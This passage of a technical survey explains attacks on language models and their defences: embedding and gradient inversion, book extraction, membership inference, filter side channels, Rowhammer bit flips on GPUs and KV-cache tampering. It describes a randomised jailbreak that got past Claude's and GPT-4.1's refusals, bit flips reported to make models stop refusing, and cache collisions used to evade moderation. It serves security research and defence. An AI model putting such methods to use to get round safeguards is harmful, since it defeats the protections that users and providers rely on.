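With more tokens, each row is a weighted sum of all their vectors. Suppose a participant's texts contain 500 different tokens, the layer is 4,096 wide and its inputs are token vectors without position information. The rows then lie in a subspace of at most 500 dimensions. The attacker can check which of the vocabulary's vectors lie in that subspace. Those vectors very likely represent tokens from the texts, but the attacker still has to work out the tokens' order. The test stops working once the texts contain enough different tokens to fill all 4,096 dimensions, so large batches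 offer some protection.

Published attacks often search for text that would produce the same gradient as the one the attacker has obtained. Słowikowski and Majewski cite *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, a 2019 paper that reconstructed training examples this way, and LAMP, which adds a language model to favour plausible wording. According to a comparison by Dong and colleagues, earlier gradient attacks had scaled to models with 7 billion parameters and texts of up to 512 tokens. These attacks recover a participant's text during training, and the attacker needs both the model and the gradient.

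### What the defences cost

A defence has to remove enough information to stop an attacker while leaving the vectors useful. The first two rows below concern embeddings, where the drawback is worse search results. The others concern hidden states from the middle of Llama 3 8B, where the drawback is lower accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Defence | Effect on recovery | Cost |
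|---|---|---|
| Random noise on embeddings, scale 0.01 | BLEU fell to 13% of its original value | Search quality down by about 2% |
| Rounding embeddings to eight bits | BLEU fell from 36–63 to 16–27 | Almost none |
| Rounding the model's weights to four bits | Almost none | Slightly lower MMLU score |
| Random noise on the model's input vectors, scale 0.01 | Almost none | MMLU score below 40% |
| Deleting at least 70% of the hidden-state values | Similarity to the original still above 70 out of 100 | MMLU score close to guessing |

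Embeddings seem easier to protect than hidden states because a search only needs the right document to stay closest to the query, while hidden states have to preserve enough detail for all the remaining layers. Adding more noise to the input vectors stopped the attack by Dong and colleagues, but the model then answered no better than chance.

Noise and rounding may protect embeddings less well against attacks trained to handle them. Morris and colleagues tested noise against a version of Vec2Text trained on clean embeddings, and they acknowledge that training on noisy ones could improve the attack. Seputis and colleagues tested rounding with the existing attack models, which could also improve if trained on rounded embeddings. Rounding disrupted the existing attack, but it leaves more than enough capacity for the text. A GTR-base embedding has 768 numbers, so it can still hold 6,144 bits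 after rounding to eight bits each, while a 32-token text from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs only about 480.

Dong and colleagues also tested *differential privacy*, which adds noise to limit how much any output can depend on the input. Changing the input can alter the probability of an output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon=5{,}000$, which allows almost any leak, the model lost little accuracy and the attack worked as well as before. Lowering $\varepsilon$ made the model nearly useless before it stopped the attack.

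For a search database, a client could instead multiply every embedding by a secret rotation matrix $R$. Rotations preserve the dot products used for search, $(Re)\cdot(Rf)=e\cdot f$, so search quality would stay the same. Vec2Text would fail at first because its guesses and the stolen vectors would no longer share a coordinate system. But an operator who knew the text of 768 documents with linearly independent GTR-base embeddings could solve for $R$, and a database that includes public web pages might easily contain that many. Projecting the vectors into fewer dimensions would permanently discard information, but it would also reduce search quality somewhat.

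Ordinary encryption protects the vectors on a stolen disk, but the database has to decrypt them to search them. *Homomorphic encryption* allows calculations on encrypted data, so the operator never sees the vectors, but Dong and colleagues consider its current overhead too high for language models. They recommend confidential virtual machines as a more immediate option. These would stop an operator from copying the vectors directly, although attacks such as SparSEEty can recover text from a virtual machine's memory accesses.

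### Long prompts and large models

Companies often embed passages longer than those in the experiments. Morris and colleagues tested texts of up to 128 tokens, while popular embedding models accept thousands. At 128 tokens, Vec2Text had a BLEU score of 14.5 on one collection of news articles, and Seputis and colleagues obtained only 7.9. Better attacks may recover more, but the published results give little reason to think anyone can reconstruct a long document from a single embedding.

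SipIt, the most accurate method for recovering text from hidden states, has had the narrowest tests. Its recovery rates come from prompts of 10 or 20 tokens, although Nikolaou and colleagues also timed it on prompts of up to 200. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took an average of 549 seconds to recover 10 tokens. At that rate, a prompt of 4,112 tokens would take about 63 hours on one data-centre GPU. An attacker could still wait that long for a valuable document.

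The largest model in these recovery tests was Llama 3.3 70B. Dong and colleagues' attack using the model's weights achieved a token F1 of 88.3 on long mental-health prompts, but it ran seven times slower and used ten times more memory than on a smaller model. Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions in a model of similar size but didn't try to recover its prompts. The models in both papers are dense, whereas many leading models are mixtures of experts. Their routers switch abruptly from one set of experts to another, so they don't meet the theorem's smoothness condition. Such a model might still give every realistic prompt a different state, but showing this would require a separate proof or tests.

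## Recovering training data from a finished model

Gradients expose a participant's text only during training. A developer can delete both the gradients and the texts afterward, but the finished model may still contain some of those texts, and people who query it can sometimes recover them.

### The original model inversion

The term *model inversion* comes from medical research. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied models that use a patient's genes and background to recommend a dose of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. They showed that an attacker with the model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. Suppose a model recommends 5 milligrams a day for a 60-year-old man with one variant of a gene and 3 milligrams for an otherwise identical man with another variant. Someone who knows the man's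 age and dose can run the model with each variant and see which one produces that dose.

A year later, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, extended the idea to models that output a confidence score with each prediction. With a facial-recognition model, for example, an attacker can keep adjusting an image until the model gives a high confidence score for a particular person.

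These attacks don't have to recover a training record. The warfarin calculation would work just as well on a patient whose data the developer never used, because it relies on a general relationship between genes and dose. Language models, however, can memorise a document and reproduce its exact words.

### Measuring memorisation

The usual test takes 100 tokens from a text in the training data and splits them in half. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, the suffix. In the simplest version, the model always picks its most likely token, so the test gives a yes or a no. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated the probability of the suffix when the model picks tokens with some randomness, as chatbots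 usually do:

$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}),$$

where $z_t$ is token number $t$ of the true text. They didn't have to generate thousands of replies to estimate this. They ran the true passage through the model once and multiplied the probabilities it gave to the 50 suffix tokens.

Even high probabilities shrink quickly when multiplied 50 times. If every token has the same probability, the results are:

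| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | About 10¹⁵ |

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.1%. To check that ordinary guessing couldn't reach this threshold, they ran the test on books published after the models' training. In one novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of one in 10¹⁵. They also tested Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books. From one such book, it could reproduce only famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible, which it had probably seen elsewhere. A high probability is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorised a passage, but weaker evidence of which document it came from.

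### From short passages to whole books

In 2021, Carlini and others published *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in early research, attackers who could only query a model recovered hundreds of exact training passages, some of them rare and sensitive. Later studies found that models memorise more when they are larger or are trained on the same text repeatedly.

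Chatbots are harder to test because they tend to answer a prefix instead of continuing it. In 2023, Nasr and others got around this with a simple, repetitive prompt that made ChatGPT produce training text unrelated to the prompt. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), their study counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a collection of text that developers had probably used for training. The longest match had slightly over 4,000 characters.

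Cooper and colleagues looked for much longer passages. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. In each book, they tested 100-token passages starting every ten characters, and calculated the share of the book that lay within at least one extractable suffix. The table shows this share for three probability thresholds.

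| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, the same book | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, the same book | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Results were low for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta for training on their books, and similarly low for most of the 200 books tested. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, yet it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average is therefore a poor guide to any particular author's risk. The sample of 200 also doesn't give a reliable average, because the researchers picked half of the books deliberately, including popular books they expected models to have memorised.

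Giving the model more of the text can reveal more memorisation. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. This shows that the model contains much of the novel, but an attacker who has to supply 800 tokens to get the next 50 must already have most of the book.

Extracting *Harry Potter* required no such help. Starting from the first few words, Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers generated the text 50 tokens at a time, using a search that compares several continuations and keeps the most probable. When generation would have stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter's heading. They describe this book as an extreme case.

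All the 50-token results require exact matches, so a single changed comma counts as a failure. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports substantially more memorisation when the test also accepts nearly identical text.

### Extraction from commercial models

Commercial chatbots don't give researchers this much control. Their developers also train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text and may filter their replies. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them between mid-August and mid-September 2025, mainly on books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If it got most of the next few words right, they repeatedly asked it to keep going, without supplying any more of the original text.

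Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak that makes random changes to the wording and spelling of a request until one version succeeds. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs exclude the jailbreak.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
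|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The share includes only nearly exact passages with at least 100 matching words, which makes chance matches very unlikely. As a further check, the researchers tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained, and every model failed at the first step.

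The researchers used different settings for each model, chosen to recover as much text as possible, and mostly reported the best run, so these figures don't rank the models by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it produced more of the book when the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. Its 4.0% partly reflects how well its safeguards worked against one procedure. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost entirely, two of them still under copyright in the United States.

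Ahmed and colleagues notified the four developers on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report, but the paper mentions no reply from xAI. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, though the researchers don't link its removal to their report. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

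These results matter mostly for legal reasons, because a reader has no need to pay $120 for an imperfect copy of a novel. In two American lawsuits, judges ruled that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, and both noted that the authors had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work. A German court ruled that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, and OpenAI has appealed. The results are weaker evidence about private documents. Popular books and their quotations appear in many places online, but a medical letter may appear only once in the training data, so a model is less likely to memorise it.

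The experiment also shows that extraction overlaps with jailbreaking, since the same request needed a jailbreak on two models but worked without one on the other two. The jailbreak benchmark HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, so getting a model to recite a novel could count as a jailbreak in one study and as training-data extraction in another. Any count of research on either attack depends on how the person counting classifies such cases.

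### Was this text in the training data?

The simplest form of membership inference measures the model's *loss* on a text, which is lower when the model predicts its tokens well, and treats a low loss as evidence that the model trained on that text. But a model can predict a common phrase or a standard legal notice well without having trained on that particular copy.

Stronger attacks compare the target with *reference models*, which the attacker trains on random samples of similar data. For any given text, some of these models have seen it and others haven't. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, uses them to estimate

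$$\Lambda=\frac{p(\ell\mid\text{text in the training data})}{p(\ell\mid\text{text not in the training data})},$$

where $\ell$ is the target model's loss on the text. Suppose the loss averages 2.0 for reference models that trained on a text and 2.3 for those that didn't, with the same spread in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.05, it probably trained on the text. The difference between the two groups is usually too small to be this clear.

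Researchers measure these attacks by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, note that several studies had reported an AUC of about 0.8. Those studies compared older texts, treated as training data, with texts from after the model's training cutoff. But newer texts mention different events and people, so an attack could score well by recognising a text's age. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, note that methods with no access to the model can do far better than the published attacks on the same tests.

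When researchers compared similar texts instead, many attacks did little better than guessing. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives several reasons. One document has little influence on a model trained on a very large collection, and much of its wording may appear in other documents. It also becomes less clear what counts as being in the training data. A text outside the training data may share long passages with one inside it, and a paraphrase can preserve private information without matching the original.

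To test whether the attacks were too weak, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on a much larger scale. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models in each attack. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 barely improved the attack. Repetition had a much larger effect. When a model trained twice on half the data, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

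An outsider would struggle to match even these results, since training 128 copies of a leading commercial model would be extremely expensive. In the tests, how easily an attacker could detect that a text was in the training data also did not correlate with how easily they could extract it. So even if membership inference fails on a document, a developer can't conclude that the model won't reproduce it.

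Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid comparing old texts with new ones. Wang and colleagues use open models whose developers published the training data and copies of the model saved during training. For a copy saved halfway through, texts from the first half of training are members and texts from the second half are non-members, but all come from the same mixture. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports results for 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, using members and non-members matched for similarity. The best attack had an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematical texts were much easier to detect than other kinds, and changing the type of text shifted the AUC of some attacks by up to 0.42.

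An AUC of 0.68 would be little use for checking one person's document. If the scores of training texts and other texts followed bell curves of equal width, an attacker who accepted a 1% false-positive rate would detect about 5% of the training texts. If only one candidate text in 100 was in the training data, about 95% of the attacker's positive results would be wrong. A long, unusual passage reproduced by the model is much better evidence that a text was in the training data, but models reproduce such passages from only a small share of texts.

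### Leaks from filters and deduplication

Developers try to prevent memorised text from leaking by removing duplicates from the training data and by blocking replies that copy that data. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed that both measures can create new leaks. Unlike the timing and cache attacks in earlier sections, their attacks require no physical measurements. The attacker sends queries and reads the replies, and the attack on deduplication also requires adding data to the training set.

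A filter that stops a model from producing any 20-token sequence found in its training data can reveal what that data contains. If the model produces a 20-token sequence, the attacker knows that the sequence isn't in the data. To test whether a sequence is in the data, the attacker repeats it several times in the prompt, which normally leads a capable model to copy it again. If the model still avoids the final token, the filter has probably blocked it.

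Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with an optional filter against copying its training data. They tested Copilot on changes to a popular software project from different times. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce all the code added after October 2021, which suggests that GitHub had collected its training data by then.

An attacker can also recover a secret by testing one token at a time, as with a shared prefix cache. The researchers simulated this with GPT-Neo, a family of open models, by adding 1,000 private security keys to the filter's list of training text without training the models on them. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries for each. A model with 125 million parameters leaked as many keys as one with 2.7 billion because the information came from the filter. This is strong evidence against filters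 that check every training document, but a provider might notice 340,000 similar queries.

Deduplication can reveal whether an item was in the training set if the developer deletes every copy of a repeated item. An attacker who suspects that a photograph is in the set can contribute another copy with a deliberately wrong label. If the original is present, the developer's software removes both. If it is absent, the attacker's copy stays and the model learns the wrong label, which the attacker can detect later. In tests on small images, this attack identified 98% of the training images with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. LiRA, an attack that doesn't exploit deduplication, identified 2.7%. The researchers also describe a version for text that could reveal one unknown word in a known document, such as the diagnosis on a medical form.

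Even training with differential privacy doesn't prevent this leak if the developer removes duplicates first. The privacy guarantee covers the data that remains after deduplication, but one photograph can determine whether hundreds of similar ones remain. With 256 near-copies of one image, a system with a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 3 had a true $\varepsilon$ of at least 22. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because models are much more likely to memorise repeated text and an attacker can exploit the leak only by planting data before training.

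## Changing a model's behaviour through memory faults and altered caches

A fault attack changes a trained model while it is running, by altering bits in the memory that holds its weights or stored conversations. This differs from planting data before training, which influences what the model learns. As with the processor side channels, the attacker usually has to run a program on the same machine as the model. People who rent time on a shared GPU can do this, and since 2025 researchers have shown that such a program can corrupt another user's data on the same GPU.

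### One flipped bit

A computer's working memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Rowhammer attacks work because reading one row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program reads the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose enough charge for its bit to flip. The program never accesses the row that changes, so the rules that keep programs out of each other's memory don't prevent the flip.

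*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Manufacturers added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have found ways around them. According to *TFL*, the first attack on the newer DDR5 memory worked on only one of ten modules, while a later attack flipped bits reliably.

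The effect on a model depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format represents a weight with one sign bit $s$, five exponent bits that encode a whole number $e$, and ten fraction bits that encode a whole number $m$. For ordinary values, the weight is

$$(-1)^s\times 2^{\,e-15}\times\left(1+\frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.5. Its exponent bits are 01110, which is 14 in decimal, and its other bits are all 0.

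| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.500488 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit (01110 becomes 11110, or 30) | 32,768 |

The last flip makes the weight 65,536 times larger. A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the results. If the input for this weight is 0.1, its contribution rises from 0.05 to about 3,277, which can outweigh thousands of others in the same sum.

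In BF16, which many language models use, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ because the format has eight exponent bits. Values this large can cause errors that stop the program, which an operator would notice. An eight-bit integer always stays between −128 and 127, so attackers usually need more flips to do the same damage. Most flips do little in any format. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that corrupting a random bit doesn't disrupt a language model.

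### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar were the first to cause Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card, the Nvidia A6000. This is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that customers can also rent in the cloud. They found eight bits that would flip in the four sections of memory they tested. They found none on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on a laptop's RTX 3080.

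They then used single flips to damage five image classifiers. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 80% to below 0.1%, and the others did no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories. Two of the four flips tried had this effect because they changed the highest exponent bit of a weight. The other two changed fraction bits and shifted accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attacker didn't need to know the weights, and on average eight attempts were enough, with the model in different places in memory. However, the researchers did not test any language models, and the attack required error correction to be off and both users' data to be in the same section of memory.

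Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, are more general. They corrupt the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. A changed entry can give the attacker's program access to memory that belongs to someone else. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* quotes the GDDRHammer researchers as saying that an attacker can read and write all of the main processor's memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge work only on computers with the IOMMU turned off. This hardware limits which parts of main memory the GPU can reach. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, because it exploits bugs in Nvidia's driver. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPUBreach also extracted secret keys from an Nvidia cryptography library and reduced the accuracy of models.

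An attacker with this much control has little reason to search for a sensitive weight, because they could read customers' prompts directly or replace the whole model.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) reported far more bit flips than any earlier GPU attack. The table uses the paper's comparison, with earlier counts from the original papers.

| Attack | Graphics card | Flips per gigabyte |
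|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

### Error correction and Nvidia's response

Nvidia confirmed the GPUHammer flaw after receiving a report in January 2025, and it recommends error-correcting code (ECC) as the main defence. On these cards, ECC appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte group and detect two. Three flips can look like a different single error, so the hardware may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. Before GPUThor, flips were so rare that two almost never fell in the same group, and ECC stopped all the GPU attacks.

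With ECC off, GPUThor found 387 groups with two bit flips and two groups with three, across four types of card. With ECC on, its attack caused an average of one uncorrectable error per hour on an A6000. Each error disables the GPU until somebody resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. The attack also took control of the computer with ECC on. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after it detects an error, and until then a program can still use the corrupted data.

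Nvidia's public response has mostly been advice. Researchers reported GPUBreach to Nvidia on 11 November 2025, and CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* reports that Nvidia said it might update its existing Rowhammer advisory. Google acknowledged the attack's severity by paying a bug bounty. Nvidia asked the GPUThor researchers to wait until 25 August 2026, when it planned to release a security notice.

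None of these studies flipped bits in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of the data-centre GPUs that run many of the largest models. The failed attempt on the A100 is some evidence that HBM is harder to attack, but that GPU corrects single errors inside its memory chips, which could have hidden flips from the researchers. Tests with specialised equipment have also flipped bits in an older generation of HBM.

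### Flips in hardware and flips in software

To attack a language model this way, someone has to find a bit that does damage when flipped, then flip it in a real machine. Researchers can study the first step by editing a copy of the weights in software, which is much easier than flipping bits in hardware. The table separates evidence from software edits from evidence on real machines.

| Attack | Effect | What the attacker must know | Evidence |
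|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Image classifiers reduced to guessing | Which memory cells can flip | Physical flips on an A6000, with ECC off |
| SBFA | Language models fail standard tests | All the weights | Weights edited in software |
| TFL | A chosen false answer to a chosen question | All the weights | Software, plus physical flips in a CPU's memory |
| Invisible Hands | Wrong answers, or one answer to everything | The model's architecture | Analysis of a public copy; assumes that Rowhammer can reach the chosen bits |
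| Groundhog | Replies that run to the length limit | All the weights of a mixture-of-experts model | Main figure from switching off experts in software |

Guo and colleagues tested SBFA on seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In BF16, one bit flip reduced every model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU to 0%, from original scores of 53% to 77%. Random guessing would score far higher than 0%, so the models had probably stopped giving valid answers rather than choosing wrong ones. Users would notice this quickly, but the altered weight is harder to spot because SBFA uses only flips that keep it within its layer's normal range.

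A single bit flip made in software can still be very hard to reproduce in hardware. Of the roughly 112 billion bits in Qwen2.5-7B, the search found eight that could each push the MMLU score below guessing. The attacker has to get one of those eight onto a memory cell that will flip. At GPUHammer's rate, about one bit in 540 million can flip. If those cells were scattered at random, a random placement of the model would put one of the eight bits on such a cell about once in 67 million tries, or about once in 9,400 tries at GPUThor's rate on the same card. An attacker who can influence the placement would do better, but the cell also has to flip in the right direction.

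TFL is more selective than SBFA. In the paper's example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers unrelated questions correctly. This takes up to 50 flips, each in the right place. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) reports that TFL was also demonstrated with physical flips in a CPU's memory, and cites another attack that used flips in a GPU's memory to make models stop refusing harmful requests.

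Most of these attacks assume that the attacker has the exact weights, which is realistic for a public model but not for one that a company keeps secret. Invisible Hands requires only that the attacker know the architecture and have a public model that shares it. Almalky and colleagues argue that the vulnerable positions stay the same when somebody fine-tunes the model for a new task, so a hospital that adapts a public model wouldn't be safe just because it kept the result private. The argument is weaker for a model trained from scratch, since its weights could be quite different even with the same architecture.

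*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that aims to run up a customer's bill. In a mixture-of-experts model, a few experts strongly influence when a reply ends. If the model stops sending tokens to them, it may keep writing, and the customer pays for every token. The paper reports that switching off an average of fewer than four experts increased reply length by 5,912%, to about 60 times the normal length.

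The 60-fold figure depends heavily on the tasks. Replies couldn't exceed 1,024 tokens, so an increase that large is possible only if normal replies are very short. Some of the tests asked for a brief label, such as the subject of a news story. On one of these, DeepSeek-V2 Lite's replies became about 380 times longer, so its normal replies were typically only a few tokens long. A normal reply of 500 tokens could only about double before reaching the limit. The experiments also used A100s, the data-centre GPUs on which GPUHammer found no bit flips.

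### Replacing part of a conversation's cache

A flipped weight affects everyone who uses that copy of the model until the operator reloads it, while the effects of tampering with the KV cache can be limited to a single conversation.

Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, asked Qwen 3 models to explain how to make espresso. Partway through each reply, they replaced some of the cached keys and values with those from a text about the life cycle of stars. In 64 of 324 test configurations, the reply changed topic. Sometimes it switched to stars at once, and in one case it discussed coffee for about 800 more tokens first. Even after long passages about stars, the models often finished with a table about coffee. The researchers suggest that a model fixes parts of a reply's structure early.

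All 64 changes of topic occurred when the researchers replaced the chosen positions in every layer. The listed settings imply that a third of the configurations did this, so their success rate was probably about 59%. The study used only one pair of topics. The attacker must already be able to read and write the cache. Someone with that access might be able to recover the user's text anyway, so the attack is most useful for changing a reply without altering the visible prompt.

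According to Wang and colleagues, CacheTrap (2026) identifies bits in cached values that, when flipped, trigger behaviour chosen by the attacker. It also reproduced GPUHammer's bit flips, but in a separate test, so there is evidence for each half of the attack but less for the two combined.

### Redirecting a request to someone else's text

BlockJack changes the record of where cached values are stored, not the values themselves. vLLM numbers its cache blocks and keeps a table of which ones belong to each request. Suppose an attacker's text is in block 6 (0110 in binary) and another customer's is in block 7 (0111). If the last bit of the attacker's table entry flips, the attacker's request reads the other customer's block. The new number is valid, so an engine that doesn't check who owns the block will continue as normal.

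In one demonstration, the attacker asked about flu while the victim asked about stage 2 lung cancer. After the researchers changed one entry in software, the attacker received a reply about lung cancer treatments. They produced the same kind of leak in all seven models they tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters.

Changing the victim's entry has the opposite effect. The victim describes crushing chest pain and numbness in one arm, but the model processes the attacker's description of mild pain after a meal. Its reply suggests that food and stress may be the cause, instead of telling the victim to seek help immediately. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of substitution on 248 medical scenarios. Depending on the model and the judge, 5.2% to 41.1% of the altered replies recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the victim's question.

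Those rates are uncertain because five language models judged the replies, and their ratings sometimes differed widely. For Llama 3.2 1B, one judge's ratings gave a rate of 5.2% and another's gave 31.9%. The researchers checked how well the judges could tell whether a reply matched a question, which is a different skill from judging medical urgency. Most of the changes in urgency were only one step on a four-step scale.

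The researchers then tried BlockJack with real memory faults on a desktop with DDR4 memory that ran Llama 3.2 1B on its CPU. They tried each attack ten times, for up to 90 minutes each time. Leaking the victim's text succeeded in three attempts, and altering the victim's reply succeeded in eight. The faults changed the table entry as planned in 70 of 142 trials, and the expected text appeared in 60 of those 70.

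This shows that a real bit flip can have the predicted effect, but the researchers had help that an outside attacker wouldn't have. They used privileged software to put the table on a vulnerable part of memory, and they paused the serving engine while they caused the fault. In a separate test without the privileged software, they managed to place the table in only 36 of 302 attempts, each taking several minutes. They haven't demonstrated the complete attack on a GPU. The attack is also hard to aim on a busy server, where the attacker may no longer be able to predict which block holds a particular person's text. A fault could then expose or alter someone else's conversation, or do nothing useful.

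An attacker can also switch cached text without a hardware fault. *Cache Me, Catch You*, a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, examines *collisions* in serving software, where two different texts have the same cache fingerprint. If an attacker's text is already in the cache, the engine may use its stored values for another customer's request. The researchers used this to poison caches and get past content moderation. This attack is more accessible than BlockJack because the attacker only needs to send requests. The flaw is also easier to fix, by using fingerprints that make collisions very hard to find and separate salts for different customers. Serving frameworks such as vLLM have adopted countermeasures.

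### What protection costs

ECC is the most readily available defence against bit flips, and its overhead is moderate. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found that it slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. It also uses about 6.5% of the memory. ECC is off by default on these cards, and the cloud provider that supplied three of the four types of card in the GPUThor tests didn't let customers turn it on. ECC is still worth having after GPUThor because it corrects the single flips that SBFA and the image-classifier attack depend on.

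An operator can also look for changes in the weights by computing a checksum (a short number that depends on every bit) when the model loads and recomputing it from time to time. Unlike a search for unusually large weights, a good checksum would also catch SBFA's flips. The published papers on bit-flip attacks don't report the overhead of this check, but it can be roughly estimated. A full check reads every weight once, which is about the same memory traffic as generating one token with a dense model. On a server that produces 50 tokens per second for each user, one check a minute would add about 0.03% to that traffic, plus the time to compute the checksum. However, the model could give corrupted replies for up to a minute before a check found the problem.

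A fixed checksum doesn't work for the KV cache, which changes with every token. To counter BlockJack, the vLLM and Sonar projects, which maintain related serving engines, developed patches that keep a second record of which blocks belong to each request. The engine compares this record with its block table before using a block and rejects any mismatch. Both patches stopped all the corrupted entries that Wang and colleagues tested. The checks slow the engine somewhat, but the paper doesn't give a figure. They protect only the table, so they wouldn't detect a bit flip in the cached values or the model's weights.

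Newer memory designs guard against memory faults by counting how often a program opens each row and refreshing the neighbouring rows before they lose too much charge. The DDR5 standard includes such a design, but in 2025 Lin, Qu and Saileshwar knew of no commercial system that used it. GPU makers would have to add it to future memory, so it wouldn't help people who already own an A6000.

Operators can avoid much of the risk by keeping different customers' data separate. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides some data-centre GPUs to keep different users' data in separate parts of memory, and its confidential-computing mode gives one customer the whole GPU. Either blocks GPUHammer's attack on another user's model. A service can also run a separate engine for each group of customers who trust one another. A corrupted table entry then can't point to another group's text, but the service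 can no longer process the groups' requests together or reuse cached text between them.

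## How the attacks compare in access, cost, harm and repair

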